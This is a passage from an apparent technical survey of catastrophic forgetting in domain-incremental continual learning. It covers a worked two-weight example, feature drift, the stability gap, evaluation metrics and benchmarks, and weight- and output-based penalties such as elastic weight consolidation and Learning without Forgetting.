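At $k = 2$, when the model has seen each domain once, this is half the square of $\cos\theta\sin\theta$. The half comes from averaging over two domains, one of which has no error. The worst angle satisfies $\cos^2\theta = (k-1)/k$, so it is 45 degrees after one round, 30 after two and about 13 after ten. When the domains are very similar, the model forgets little at first but recovers slowly, because each round removes only a small part of the error. Whether similarity helps or hurts therefore depends on how often the domains return.

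### Longer sequences

With many domains, forgetting depends heavily on their order. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which the model sees each domain once and forgets almost everything, with the average error approaching the worst an untrained model could have as the sequence grows. Neighbouring domains in these sequences are similar, so each stage barely moves the weights towards the shared solution, and the error remaining in the weights after the last stage causes large errors on most of the domains. They also proved that forgetting must shrink towards zero as training goes on if the domains repeat in a fixed cycle or if each stage picks a domain at random.

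The earlier guarantee for random order weakened as the number of weights grew. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) removed that dependence by proving that fitting one task completely is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified objective, so results about gradient descent apply. After $k$ stages, the new bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many stages. The bound also holds, with the number of tasks in place of $k$, when every task comes up only once, so random order by itself can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) shows that if tasks come up at random, with repeats, no algorithm can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than $1/k$, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate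 Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) bounds expected forgetting for tasks drawn independently from any distribution, and its framework covers some classification problems as well as regression.

All these results assume that one model fits every task perfectly, which rules out the conflicting labels discussed earlier. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) notes that another line of theory allows random noise in the labels, and cites work suggesting that task order matters little in that setting. But the noisy version almost always needs other strong assumptions about the data. Random order also describes benchmarks such as Split MNIST, where researchers shuffle the digit pairs, better than real streams such as a malware feed, where the months arrive in sequence. Neighbouring months resemble each other, which is one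 of the two ingredients in the bad construction, so the reassuring theorems do not cover them.

### From inputs to features

A deep network's last layer does not work on raw inputs. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer combines these much as the two-weight model combined $x_1$ and $x_2$. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used this to extend the argument. In their simplified model, the features $g_\mu$ stay frozen after the first task and only the last layer trains on the second. One training step then changes the output for an old input $x$ by

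$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad \Theta(x, x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss and the sum runs over the new training examples $x'$. In the two-weight model the features are simply the inputs, so $\Theta$ is $x_A \cdot x_B = -2$, and the move of 0.6 along $x_B$ changed A's output by $-1.2$. If old and new features do not overlap, the old outputs stay put. If the two tasks are identical, the overlap is large but further training only confirms what the last layer already does. Forgetting peaks somewhere between.

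Ramasesh and colleagues blended the images and labels of a second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and found that intermediate blends caused the most forgetting. Their other experiments show that similarity is hard to judge from outside the network because it depends on the features the network has learned. A network that had learned to tell two animals apart forgot less when the next task also involved animals than when it involved vehicles. But after a network had learned two animals and two vehicles together, a second task with new animals hurt the old animals more than the old vehicles. Training on both kinds had produced features that separate animals from vehicles, so the old vehicles were unrelated to the new task. The network trained only on animals had not learned that separation, so vehicles were moderately similar to its first task and caused more forgetting.

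Ramasesh and colleagues saw the same pattern when the inputs changed and the labels stayed fixed. They trained a network on six broad categories, including medium mammals (foxes and porcupines) and small mammals (hamsters and mice). They then changed the medium mammals to possums and raccoons, and the small mammals to shrews and squirrels. Large carnivores lost more accuracy than appliances, food containers and vehicles.

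*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) lists further studies that found the most interference at intermediate similarity, but notes that they predict when forgetting happens, not how the features change. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, reports that less similar tasks are always forgotten more. Two differences reduce the conflict. Its tests measure dissimilarity by the number of classes two tasks do not share, which is always zero in domain-incremental learning. Its theory concerns an upper bound on forgetting, which can rise while actual forgetting falls. Evron and colleagues make the same objection to using a bound in an earlier theory that blamed similar tasks for forgetting.

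### Which layers change, and what the features lose

The frozen-feature model is an approximation, because in practice all layers train. Ramasesh and colleagues measured how similar each layer's features for the same images were before and after training on a second task. Features changed little in the layers near the input and a lot in those near the output. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected accuracy on it, so learning it required little change in them. Both findings held when the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were split into two tasks and for their input-shift task. On CIFAR-10, resetting the top layers to their earlier values restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the bottom layers did not. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and replay of old examples both worked mainly by keeping the upper layers stable.

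A *linear probe* can separate damage to the features from damage to the last layer. The researcher freezes the trained network, collects its features for the old data, trains a new last layer on them and measures its accuracy. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines forgetting in the features as the drop in the probe's accuracy between the end of the old task and a later point. In one test by Ramasesh and colleagues, a network's accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task fell from 77.1% to 59.2% after it trained on the second, but a linear model trained on its internal activations reached 75.9%. The same kind of linear model reached only 42% on the activations of an untrained network. The trained network seemed to have kept almost all the information it needed for the first task, but its last layer could no longer use it properly.

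A high probe score on the first task may reflect new learning instead of retained learning, because features learned on the second task can also be useful for the first. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, 2023) separated the two by measuring how much training on a task improved the features for that task's data and how much of that improvement survived. By this measure, forgetting in the features tends to be as catastrophic as at the output, although it is small in absolute terms. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 image classes, split into a sequence of tasks. The probe's accuracy on the fifth task rose while the network trained on that task, then quickly fell back to its earlier level.

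Few such measurements exist for domain-incremental learning. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) compared all three kinds of incremental learning on CIFAR-100. Training had four stages of 25 classes, with 5% of the old data replayed and only ten features going into the last layer. The table shows the accuracy lost on earlier stages, in percentage points.

| Setting | Lost at the output | Lost in the features |
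|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |

About three quarters of the loss in the domain-incremental setting was in the features, compared with half in the class-incremental setting. This probably overstates how much domain changes damage features, because the "domains" reused the same 25 labels for different classes, so one label might mean apples in the first stage and tractors in the second. Nothing learned about apples helps with tractors, and the network has to group unrelated images under one label. Training on photographs of apples and then on drawings of them would presumably do less damage. Pretrained networks lost almost nothing from their features, even with very little replay.

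Lanzillotta and colleagues also explain how a network can keep information about old data but stop using it. After long training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights line up with those averages. Without replay, the old data's averages end up perpendicular to every direction the last layer uses. Differences between old classes may persist in the remaining directions, but the last layer's output no longer depends on them. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, then gradually erases what is left. It multiplies the remaining averages by $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. At their settings for CIFAR-100 with replay ($\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$), halving the averages would take about 69,000 steps, which is slow compared with the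 collapse at the start of a new stage.

### Class averages that go out of date

Some classifiers have no trained last layer. They store the average feature vector of each class, called a *prototype*, and assign an input to the class with the nearest one. This avoids the mismatch between features and last layer, but only while the features stay where they were. The average for class $c$ after stage $t$ is

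$$\mu_c^t = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \phi_t(x_i),$$

where $\phi_t$ is the feature-producing part of the network after that stage, and $N_c$ is the number of examples of the class. When training turns $\phi_{t-1}$ into $\phi_t$, every old example moves, and the stored $\mu_c^{t-1}$ still marks the place where the class used to be. *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) calls the difference between the true average and the stored one *semantic drift*. As *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) points out, nobody can recompute the average exactly without the old examples. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) adds that the spread of each class changes along with its average, so shifting the stored point is not a full repair.

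These three papers deal with new classes. In domain-incremental learning, the new domain contains examples of every class, which makes the problem easier to overlook. A company can compute a new average for "malicious" from February's programs, but it still cannot tell where January's malicious programs now lie in the model's feature space.

### The drop at the start of each new domain

Researchers usually measure accuracy after training on a domain ends. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, measured it after every training step, for networks that replayed stored old examples alongside the new ones. Accuracy on old data dropped sharply within the first steps on a new domain and then recovered, at least in part. They named this the *stability gap*. It appeared when the domains were clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches of the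 same 126 classes, and it grew as domains became less alike. In one test, the network learned three copies of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. When the rotation between copies increased from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the lowest accuracy on each earlier copy during training, averaged over those copies, fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

One explanation for the gap is that the old and new data have gradients of different sizes. When training on a new domain begins, the network already fits the old examples, so their gradient is close to zero and the first steps depend almost entirely on the new data. The old data's gradient grows large enough to repair the old fit only after these steps have damaged it.

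The two-weight model behaves this way even if all of A stays in the training data. Suppose the weights start at $(0.1, 0.3)$, where A's error is zero, and the model trains on A and B together by gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors, with a step size of 0.1. Because A has no error, the first step is the same as if A were absent. It moves the weights by $0.1 \times 1.2 \times (1, -1)$, and A's output drops from 1 to 0.76. A now has an error too, so it affects later steps, and its output goes to 0.81, 0.84, 0.86 and eventually back to 1. The final weights are $(1, 0)$, which show no sign of the drop. The drop was avoidable, because every point on the straight line from $(0.1, 0.3)$ to $(1, 0)$ gives A an output of exactly 1, but gradient descent does not follow that line.

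Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, confirmed in real networks that the gap occurs even when training includes all the old data. On three copies of MNIST rotated by 0, 80 and 160 degrees, accuracy on old domains fell to an average low of 86.7%, although the network ended at 97.5%. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which each of five domains contains a different member of 20 broad categories, the average low was 42.9% and the final accuracy was 52.4%. They argue that better replay cannot close the gap, since full replay does not, and that the remedy must change the path the weights take during training. Other research supports the idea that a path without the dip usually exists, because simple paths of low loss tend to connect the solutions that training finds.

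However, the difference between lowest and final accuracy is an imperfect measure. When Hess and colleagues let the network see each CIFAR-100 image only once, the lowest accuracy was 35.5% and the final accuracy was 49.8%. The difference was larger than before, yet the accuracy curves showed no clear gap. Accuracy on an old domain can have a low minimum simply because the network had not yet learned that domain well.

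The stability gap can also appear without a change of domain. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which it appeared even though the data at every stage came from the same distribution. This fits the gradient explanation, since a network makes larger errors on unseen examples than on those it has already fitted, whatever their source. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) points to reports of the gap in large language models. For systems that learn by trial and error, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) note in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that evaluations have mostly measured final performance or performance at the boundaries between tasks, so temporary drops may have gone unnoticed. In practice, the gap matters when a model is used while it is still learning.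 An antivirus company can keep the drop from reaching customers by training a copy of its detector and releasing it only afterwards.

### Forgetting that differs by domain and class

The oldest domains aren't necessarily the ones a model forgets most. Under the angle formula, a model would retain domain A through any number of later domains at right angles to it, but could lose it after a single one at 45 degrees. In *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, Kong, Oh and Shin (2026) trained DINOv2, a large pretrained general-purpose image model, on the six domains of DomainNet in turn, which include clip art, photographs and quick line drawings. They report that the amount of forgetting varied substantially between domains and "is not explained by training order alone".

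They propose to track each combination of domain and class separately. For this they use a different set-up, in which DINOv2 stays frozen and only a small network on top of it trains. Before each new domain they fix a reference point for every class, the *anchor* $a_c$. For each past domain $s$ they keep no images, only averages, from which the current network reconstructs a representation $r_{s,c}$ of the class. The drift is the cosine distance between the two,

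$$\delta_{s,c} = 1 - \cos(r_{s,c},\, a_c),$$

which is zero when they point the same way. Averaged over past domains, drift reached 0.73 by the end of the sequence. With an added loss that penalises drift, and penalises it more for the pairs that have moved furthest, it stayed around 0.42. Both curves peaked while the network was learning the line drawings, the domain that looks least like the others.

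Uneven drift also distorts prototypes. If a classifier averages each class over all past domains with equal weight, one badly displaced domain pulls the shared average away from the rest. Kong and colleagues call this *prototype contamination* and give displaced domains less weight. When they used equal weights instead, the average drop from each domain's best accuracy to its final accuracy rose from 4.1 to 7.1 points. Protecting all pairs equally raised it to 8.6, and removing the protective loss raised it to 14.5.

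Those comparisons suggest that drift identifies the pairs most in need of protection, but the evidence is indirect because the uneven forgetting came from fine-tuning DINOv2 itself, while the drift was measured in the small network on top of a frozen copy. Kong and colleagues also presented the six domains in only one order, so the forgetting on a domain could reflect its own difficulty or the domains that followed it. Separating these explanations would require runs in other orders.

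## How is forgetting measured, and on what test sequences?

Forgetting varies by domain and depends on the order of training, so a single accuracy at the end gives a researcher little to go on. The usual starting point is a triangular table of results. Write $A(t, j)$ for the accuracy on domain $j$'s test data after training stage $t$. Here is an invented example with three domains, in per cent:

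| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| After stage 2 | 80 | 88 | | 84 |
| After stage 3 | 70 | 82 | 91 | 81 |

Each column follows one domain through later training. Accuracy on domain 1, for instance, fell from 90% to 70%.

### Four summaries of one table

Researchers condense the table into four numbers. Let $R_t$ be the row average after stage $t$, the mean of $A(t, 1), \dots, A(t, t)$. For $T$ domains,

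$$\text{final accuracy} = R_T, \qquad \text{average incremental accuracy} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T}{T},$$

$$\text{forgetting score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j \le t < T} A(t, j) - A(T, j)\Big),$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(A(T, j) - A(j, j)\big).$$

Final accuracy is the average of the last row, 81.0. Average incremental accuracy is the average of the row averages, (90 + 84 + 81) / 3 = 85.0. The forgetting score is the average drop from each domain's best accuracy, excluding the last domain because no training followed it. Domain 1 lost 20 points and domain 2 lost 6, so the score is 13.0. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the same domains from right after training on each one to the end of the sequence. Losses are negative, so here it is −13.0.

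The forgetting score and backward transfer have the same size and opposite signs here only because accuracy on each domain was highest right after its own stage. If training on domain 2 had raised accuracy on domain 1 to 94% before training on domain 3 lowered it to 70%, the forgetting score would be 15.0, while backward transfer would still be −13.0. Such gains are quite possible in domain-incremental learning, since later domains bring more examples of the same classes.

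All four numbers use accuracies measured at the ends of stages, so they don't capture the temporary drops in accuracy known as the stability gap. They also don't show which individual examples the model used to classify correctly and now gets wrong.

### Low forgetting without much learning

Final accuracy splits exactly into what the model learned and what it then lost:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} A(j, j) + \frac{T-1}{T} \times \text{backward transfer}.$$

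In the example this is 89.7 − 8.7 = 81.0. Suppose a second model learns domain 1 and then barely changes, so that its rows are 90, then 90 and 60, then 90, 60 and 55. Its forgetting score is 0, better than the first model's 13.0, but its final accuracy is only 68.3%. Wang and colleagues list a separate measure for this failure to learn new domains, *intransience*, which subtracts $A(k, k)$ from the accuracy that joint training reaches on domain $k$. If joint training reached 92% on domain 3, intransience there would be 1 point for the first model and 37 for the second.

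This happens with real methods too. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy on each class changed between the end of its domain's training and the end of the whole sequence. On DomainNet, the method with the least loss was one that does no training at all and only stores class averages. Its final accuracy was 40.6%, against 63.5% for the method they propose. They measured each class separately because gains on rare classes can cancel out losses on common ones in an overall forgetting score. (Their formula has the sign the wrong way round: it makes a loss negative, while their text and plots treat a loss as positive.)

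Final accuracy is hard to interpret without a lower and an upper baseline. In the domain-incremental tests by van de Ven and colleagues, one method reached 71% on Split MNIST and another reached 39% on Split CIFAR-100, a harder sequence of ten domains with ten classes each. The lower baseline, sequential fine-tuning, reached 60% on Split MNIST and 18% on Split CIFAR-100, and the upper baseline, joint training, reached 99% and 47%. The first method therefore closed 29% of the gap between the baselines, and the second closed 72%.

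Training on all domains at once gives an upper limit for sequential methods only if it trains the same parts of the network. In *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*, Oh, Kong and Shin (2026) trained a single last layer on frozen features from all of DomainNet's domains at once and got 64.1% accuracy. Several methods that learned the domains one after another beat it because they also trained small modules inside the network. Oh and colleagues rightly treat the 64.1% as a reference point, not an upper limit.

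### The standard sequences

Most image experiments on domain-incremental learning use one of these:

| Sequence | Classes | Domains, in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 digits | ordinary MNIST, then usually nine copies, each with its own fixed shuffle of the pixels |
| Rotated MNIST | 10 digits | copies of MNIST, each turned by its own angle between 0 and 180 degrees |
| CORe50 | 50 household objects | 11 recording sessions, three of them outdoors and kept for testing |
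| Office-Home | 65 everyday objects, about 15,500 images | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object, about 600,000 images | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick line drawings, photographs, sketches |
| CDDB-Hard | real and fake | fake images from GauGAN, BigGAN, Wild, WhichFaceIsReal and SAN, with real ones alongside |

In the two MNIST sequences, the researcher creates the shift by transforming one dataset. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes this as the common way to build synthetic benchmarks, which is to take an existing dataset, impose a change on it, and keep the data stationary within each task. The images in the other four sequences come from different sources, so the differences between domains are natural, but the order of the domains mostly isn't. DomainNet's order is alphabetical. CDDB, a benchmark for detecting fake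 images, simulates a detector that must keep up with new generators, but it places GauGAN before the older BigGAN.

Unlike the other test sequences, CORe50 has no separate test set for each domain $j$ in the version that Li and colleagues use. All the test images come from the three outdoor sessions, which match none of the training domains exactly. $A(t, j)$ is therefore undefined, and the usual forgetting score cannot be computed. Accuracy on this test set tended to rise during training, and for every method they compared it was higher at the end than on average over the stages. This is evidence about how well the methods generalise to new conditions, and only indirectly about forgetting.

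### Why Permuted MNIST fell out of favour

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced pixel shuffling in 2013 to test whether a network forms high-level concepts of the digits that it can reattach to new pixel positions, and they found no sign that it does. Other researchers then adopted the experiment as a general test of continual learning, but Farquhar and Gal argued in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) that it is unsuitable for this.

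Farquhar and Gal object to Permuted MNIST because a shuffled digit looks like nothing the network has seen, so the network is uncertain about it. In realistic settings, new inputs look confusingly similar to old ones, and the network makes confident mistakes. For example, a rover that drives onto a new part of Mars meets looser soil, but its sensor inputs are not shuffled. This fits the earlier result that interference peaks at intermediate similarity, since training on inputs that have almost nothing in common with the old ones leaves the old outputs mostly unchanged. Farquhar and Gal also note that virtually every proposed method does well on Permuted MNIST, so a good score there does not distinguish between methods.

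Large networks make the test easier still. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) points out that the network sees all ten digits in the first domain, so it has already learned the best way to tell them apart. One method with two layers of 2,000 units reached 98.4% over ten domains. The paper therefore recommends layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten domains. A smaller problem is that each study draws its own random shuffles, as *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) observes, so two papers reporting results on "Permuted MNIST" may have used different sequences.

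### What the sequences leave out

**Gradual change.** Nearly all of these sequences switch domains abruptly, and the algorithm is usually told when. Farquhar and Gal found that a model could detect the switches itself, because its uncertainty about each new batch jumped at the start of every new domain. A slow drift would presumably produce no such jump. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* adds that most benchmarks with abrupt changes also deliver the data in blocks that the model can revisit, so experiments on them cannot show which of the two features a method depends on.

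Many papers train on the domains in one fixed order. Li and colleagues used five random orders, and on DomainNet every method's average incremental accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points. Final accuracy varied less, by 0 to 4 points. For the method that only stores class averages, final accuracy did not change, because those averages are the same in any order, but average incremental accuracy varied by 6.8 points.

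Average incremental accuracy depends on domain order because the first domain enters every row average, while the last enters only one. With five domains, the first carries a weight of $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15)/5$, or 46%, and the last carries 4%. An easy first domain therefore raises the score, even if the method does poorly later. Methods can be compared on this metric only if they trained on the domains in the same order.

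A test sequence needs domains of reasonable size because final accuracy weights the domains equally. Oh and colleagues divided CDDB-Hard into their own training and test sets, and the five test sets contain 800, 320, 827, 160 and 33 images, in the order of the table. One image from SAN, the smallest, therefore counts as much as 24 from GauGAN, and misclassifying it lowers final accuracy by 0.6 points. One method ranked sixth of thirteen with equal weight on each domain but second with equal weight on each image, because it did badly on the two smallest domains and well on the other three.

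The effects of small domains and domain order can also combine. When Oh and colleagues reversed CDDB-Hard, their method's final accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%, but its average incremental accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.1%. In the reversed order, SAN's 33 images come first and carry that 46% weight. Oh and colleagues warn that the two averages are not comparable.

DomainNet and Office-Home have very uneven numbers of training images per class. Li and colleagues built test sets with the same number of images for each class, then grouped the classes by how common they were in training and scored each group separately. One method that averaged 57.9% on DomainNet got 61.3% on classes with more than 100 training images and 31.5% on classes with fewer than 20.

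**The cost of computing.** Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, reviewed 77 papers from four major conferences. All but three limited how many old examples a method could store, but more than half didn't mention how much computation training required. Yet they cite an estimate that storing ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs about $500, which would pay for 63 years of storage.

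In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) limited computation rather than memory, the usual constraint. They let every method keep all past data but fixed the number of training steps per stage, so a model could go through only a quarter to a half of the stored images each time. None of the methods they tested, which included elaborate ways of choosing old examples and preserving old outputs, beat a baseline that drew images at random from everything stored, and tighter budgets widened the gap. Their sequences added new images or new classes, or followed upload dates, so none is a standard domain-incremental benchmark. Still, the result suggests that rankings obtained with unlimited computation may not hold for a company that has to update its model on schedule.

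There are still reasons to limit storage. *Continual Learning* (2020), an earlier work on replay, argues that the problem is no longer interesting if memory can hold every old example, because one can then always retrain from scratch. That overlooks the case Prabhu and colleagues study, where the data fit in memory but there is too little time to retrain on all of them. Privacy is a better reason. Farquhar and Gal mention a hospital that may have to delete old patient records, though Verwimp and colleagues reply that deletion is not enough to protect privacy, since others can sometimes recover training data from the finished model. The case for a storage limit is clearest for small devices with little memory, rather than for an antivirus company's servers.

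### The case for simple benchmarks

Defenders of the simple sequences mostly accept these points but value the control that the sequences give experimenters. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* calls benchmarks of this kind "controlled instruments" that take little compute, are reproducible, and hold many factors fixed. The experiments on the stability gap depended on this control. De Lange and colleagues could widen the rotation between copies of MNIST step by step, but nobody can adjust the difference between clip art and photographs in the same way.

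Another defence of the simple MNIST sequences is that they remain unsolved. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) used Rotated and Permuted MNIST because sequential training still fell short of joint training even there. This argument has since weakened. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) values the MNIST sequences because each task is simple, the stream as a whole is hard, and small networks allow quick experiments, but it also reports that current methods exceed 99% accuracy on the versions where the model receives the task label. It therefore keeps the datasets but limits both how many old examples a method may store and how many past tasks they may come from, and forgetting reappears under these limits.

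Farquhar and Gal criticise Permuted MNIST but defend simple data, because they think that moving to harder images before fixing the design of the experiments would only produce "illusory progress". In their tests, replacing the digits with pictures of clothing lowered some scores but did not change which methods worked, whereas changing the rules of the test did. On Split MNIST, methods that protect important weights looked as good as the others when the model was told which pair of digits each image came from, but they forgot the old pairs completely when the model had to choose among all ten digits. Farquhar and Gal recommend this second version as a simple baseline, but it is class-incremental, so it does not provide an easy but fair domain-incremental test.

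If a method cannot retain five pairs of digits, there is little reason to trust it with a malware feed. A high score on such a simple sequence shows much less, because many methods achieve one.

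## Can forgetting be reduced without keeping old data?

Replaying stored examples from earlier domains is the most direct protection against forgetting, but some developers cannot store them. Neri (2026), in *Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection*, rules out replay for a system that learns from voice recordings, because European data-protection law treats speech as biometric data and gives people a right to have it erased. Two older methods need no examples from a domain once training on it has ended. Each adds a penalty to the loss on the new domain, one for moving the network's weights away from their old values and the other for moving its answers away from its old answers.

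### A penalty on changed weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced *elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC. When training on domain A ends, the algorithm saves the weights $\theta^*$ and gives each weight $i$ an importance score $F_i$. During training on domain B it then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2,$$

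where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare each term to a spring that ties a weight to its old value. $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old domain counts against the new one. The method relies on the surplus of weights in a large network, which makes it likely that some setting near the old one fits both A and B.

The score $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the network's *Fisher information matrix*:

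$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\left[\sum_o p(o \mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(o \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

For each input from A, the algorithm calculates how fast the log-probability of each class changes as weight $i$ changes. It squares these rates and averages them over the inputs and classes, weighting each class by the probability the network gives it. The result is $F_i$. A large $F_i$ means a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the network's answers on A. The calculation takes one more pass over A's data, after which the developer can delete them. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix approximates the loss's second derivatives, so the penalty estimates how much the loss on A has risen.

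*Synaptic intelligence*, from *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), uses the same kind of penalty but estimates importance during training. At every step, the algorithm multiplies each weight's change by its negative gradient to get that weight's contribution to the fall in the loss. At the end of the domain, it adds up these contributions and divides the sum by the square of the weight's net change over the domain, plus a small constant. A weight scores highly if a small change in it lowered the loss a lot.

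### What one number per weight leaves out

In the two-weight model, training on A ended at $w = (0.1, 0.3)$, where A's input $(1, 3)$ gives the correct output of 1. B's input $(1, -1)$ should also give 1 but gives $-0.2$. In linear regression, as *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) notes, the Fisher matrix is simply the covariance matrix of the inputs. For A's single input it is

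$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

EWC keeps only the diagonal, so the importance scores are 1 and 9. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes to the two weights. Fitting B exactly requires $d_1 - d_2 = 1.2$. The penalty $d_1^2 + 9d_2^2$ is then smallest at $d_1 = 1.08$ and $d_2 = -0.12$, so the first weight moves nine times as far as the second.

| Importance | Weights after B | Output for A |
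|---|---|---|
| none, or equal for both weights | (0.7, −0.3) | −0.2 |
| one number per weight: 1 and 9 | (1.18, 0.18) | 1.72 |
| the full matrix | (1, 0) | 1 |

With the diagonal scores, the model again classifies A's malicious program correctly, though its output overshoots the target by 0.72. The full matrix gives the penalty $(d_1 + 3d_2)^2$, which is exactly the squared change in A's output. Raising the first weight by 0.9 and lowering the second by 0.3 makes the penalty zero, and the model reaches the shared solution.

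The diagonal omits the 3s, which record that the two changes cancel out on A, so the penalty counts each change as separate damage. The penalty is $0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62$ for the harmless move but only 1.30 for the harmful move to $(1.18, 0.18)$. The diagonal penalty can even cause forgetting. If B's input is $(1, -1/3)$, at right angles to A's, unprotected training leaves A's output at exactly 1, but fitting B exactly under a penalty with scores of 1 and 9 raises it to 1.88.

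The network does not have to fit B exactly, and $\lambda$ sets the compromise between the loss on B and the penalty. If the loss on B is half the squared error and $\lambda = 1$, the diagonal penalty leaves A's output at 1.38 and B's at only 0.43. With the full matrix, the answer is $(1, 0)$ for any $\lambda$, because that point has no loss on B and no penalty.

Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, cite a proof that a full matrix can in principle eliminate forgetting in linear regression. For neural networks, the matrix is very large. The network for Split MNIST has about 475,000 weights, so its matrix would have more than 200 billion entries. The matrix also changes with the weights, because a neural network's second derivatives depend on them, so even the full matrix would be accurate only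 near the old solution. In linear regression the second derivatives are the same everywhere, which is why the method in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) can recover the old loss exactly by matching them.

A compromise is to keep the interactions between weights in the same layer and ignore those between layers. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this by approximating each layer's part of the matrix as a product of two much smaller ones. On fifty successive versions of Permuted MNIST, a network with only 100 units in each of two layers kept an average accuracy above 90%, almost as high as with joint training. Diagonal versions, which keep one number per weight, did considerably worse. With the interactions included, setting $\lambda$ to 3 gave similar accuracy on the first and latest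 domains, but they found no value that did this for the diagonal versions.

It is less clear that diagonal scores are better than no scores. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that protecting every weight equally left too little room to learn a new domain. Karpel and Soudry point to later experiments in which equal protection did about as well as diagonal scores. They also construct a linear regression problem where the ideal weights differ from the starting weights in only a few places, and prove that equal protection fails on it.

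Any of these penalties makes a network slower to learn as domains accumulate. Suppose $t$ earlier domains have each given a weight the same importance, and the new domain alone would prefer the value $\theta_{\text{new}}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a quadratic loss, the weight settles at

$$\frac{t\,\theta^* + \theta_{\text{new}}}{t + 1},$$

so the tenth domain moves it only a tenth of the way. *NORACL* (2026) derives this kind of decay for EWC in a network of fixed size and treats it as inevitable. In the simple case above, joint training on all the domains would settle on the same average, so the slowdown comes from the limited room in the network more than from the penalty.

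### A penalty on changed answers

*Learning without forgetting* ignores individual weights and tries to preserve what the network does. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, start by running the old network on the new domain's images and recording its output probabilities. They then train on the new labels while also pushing the network to reproduce the recorded outputs. The second part is distillation, and for one image with label $y$ the combined loss is

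$$-\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\sum_o p^{T}_{\text{old}}(o \mid x)\,\log p^{T}(o \mid x), \qquad p^T(o \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_o/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ gives more weight to the less likely classes. Li and Hoiem set $T = 2$, which changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.91 and 0.09. The method stores the old network's outputs for the new images, but no old images.

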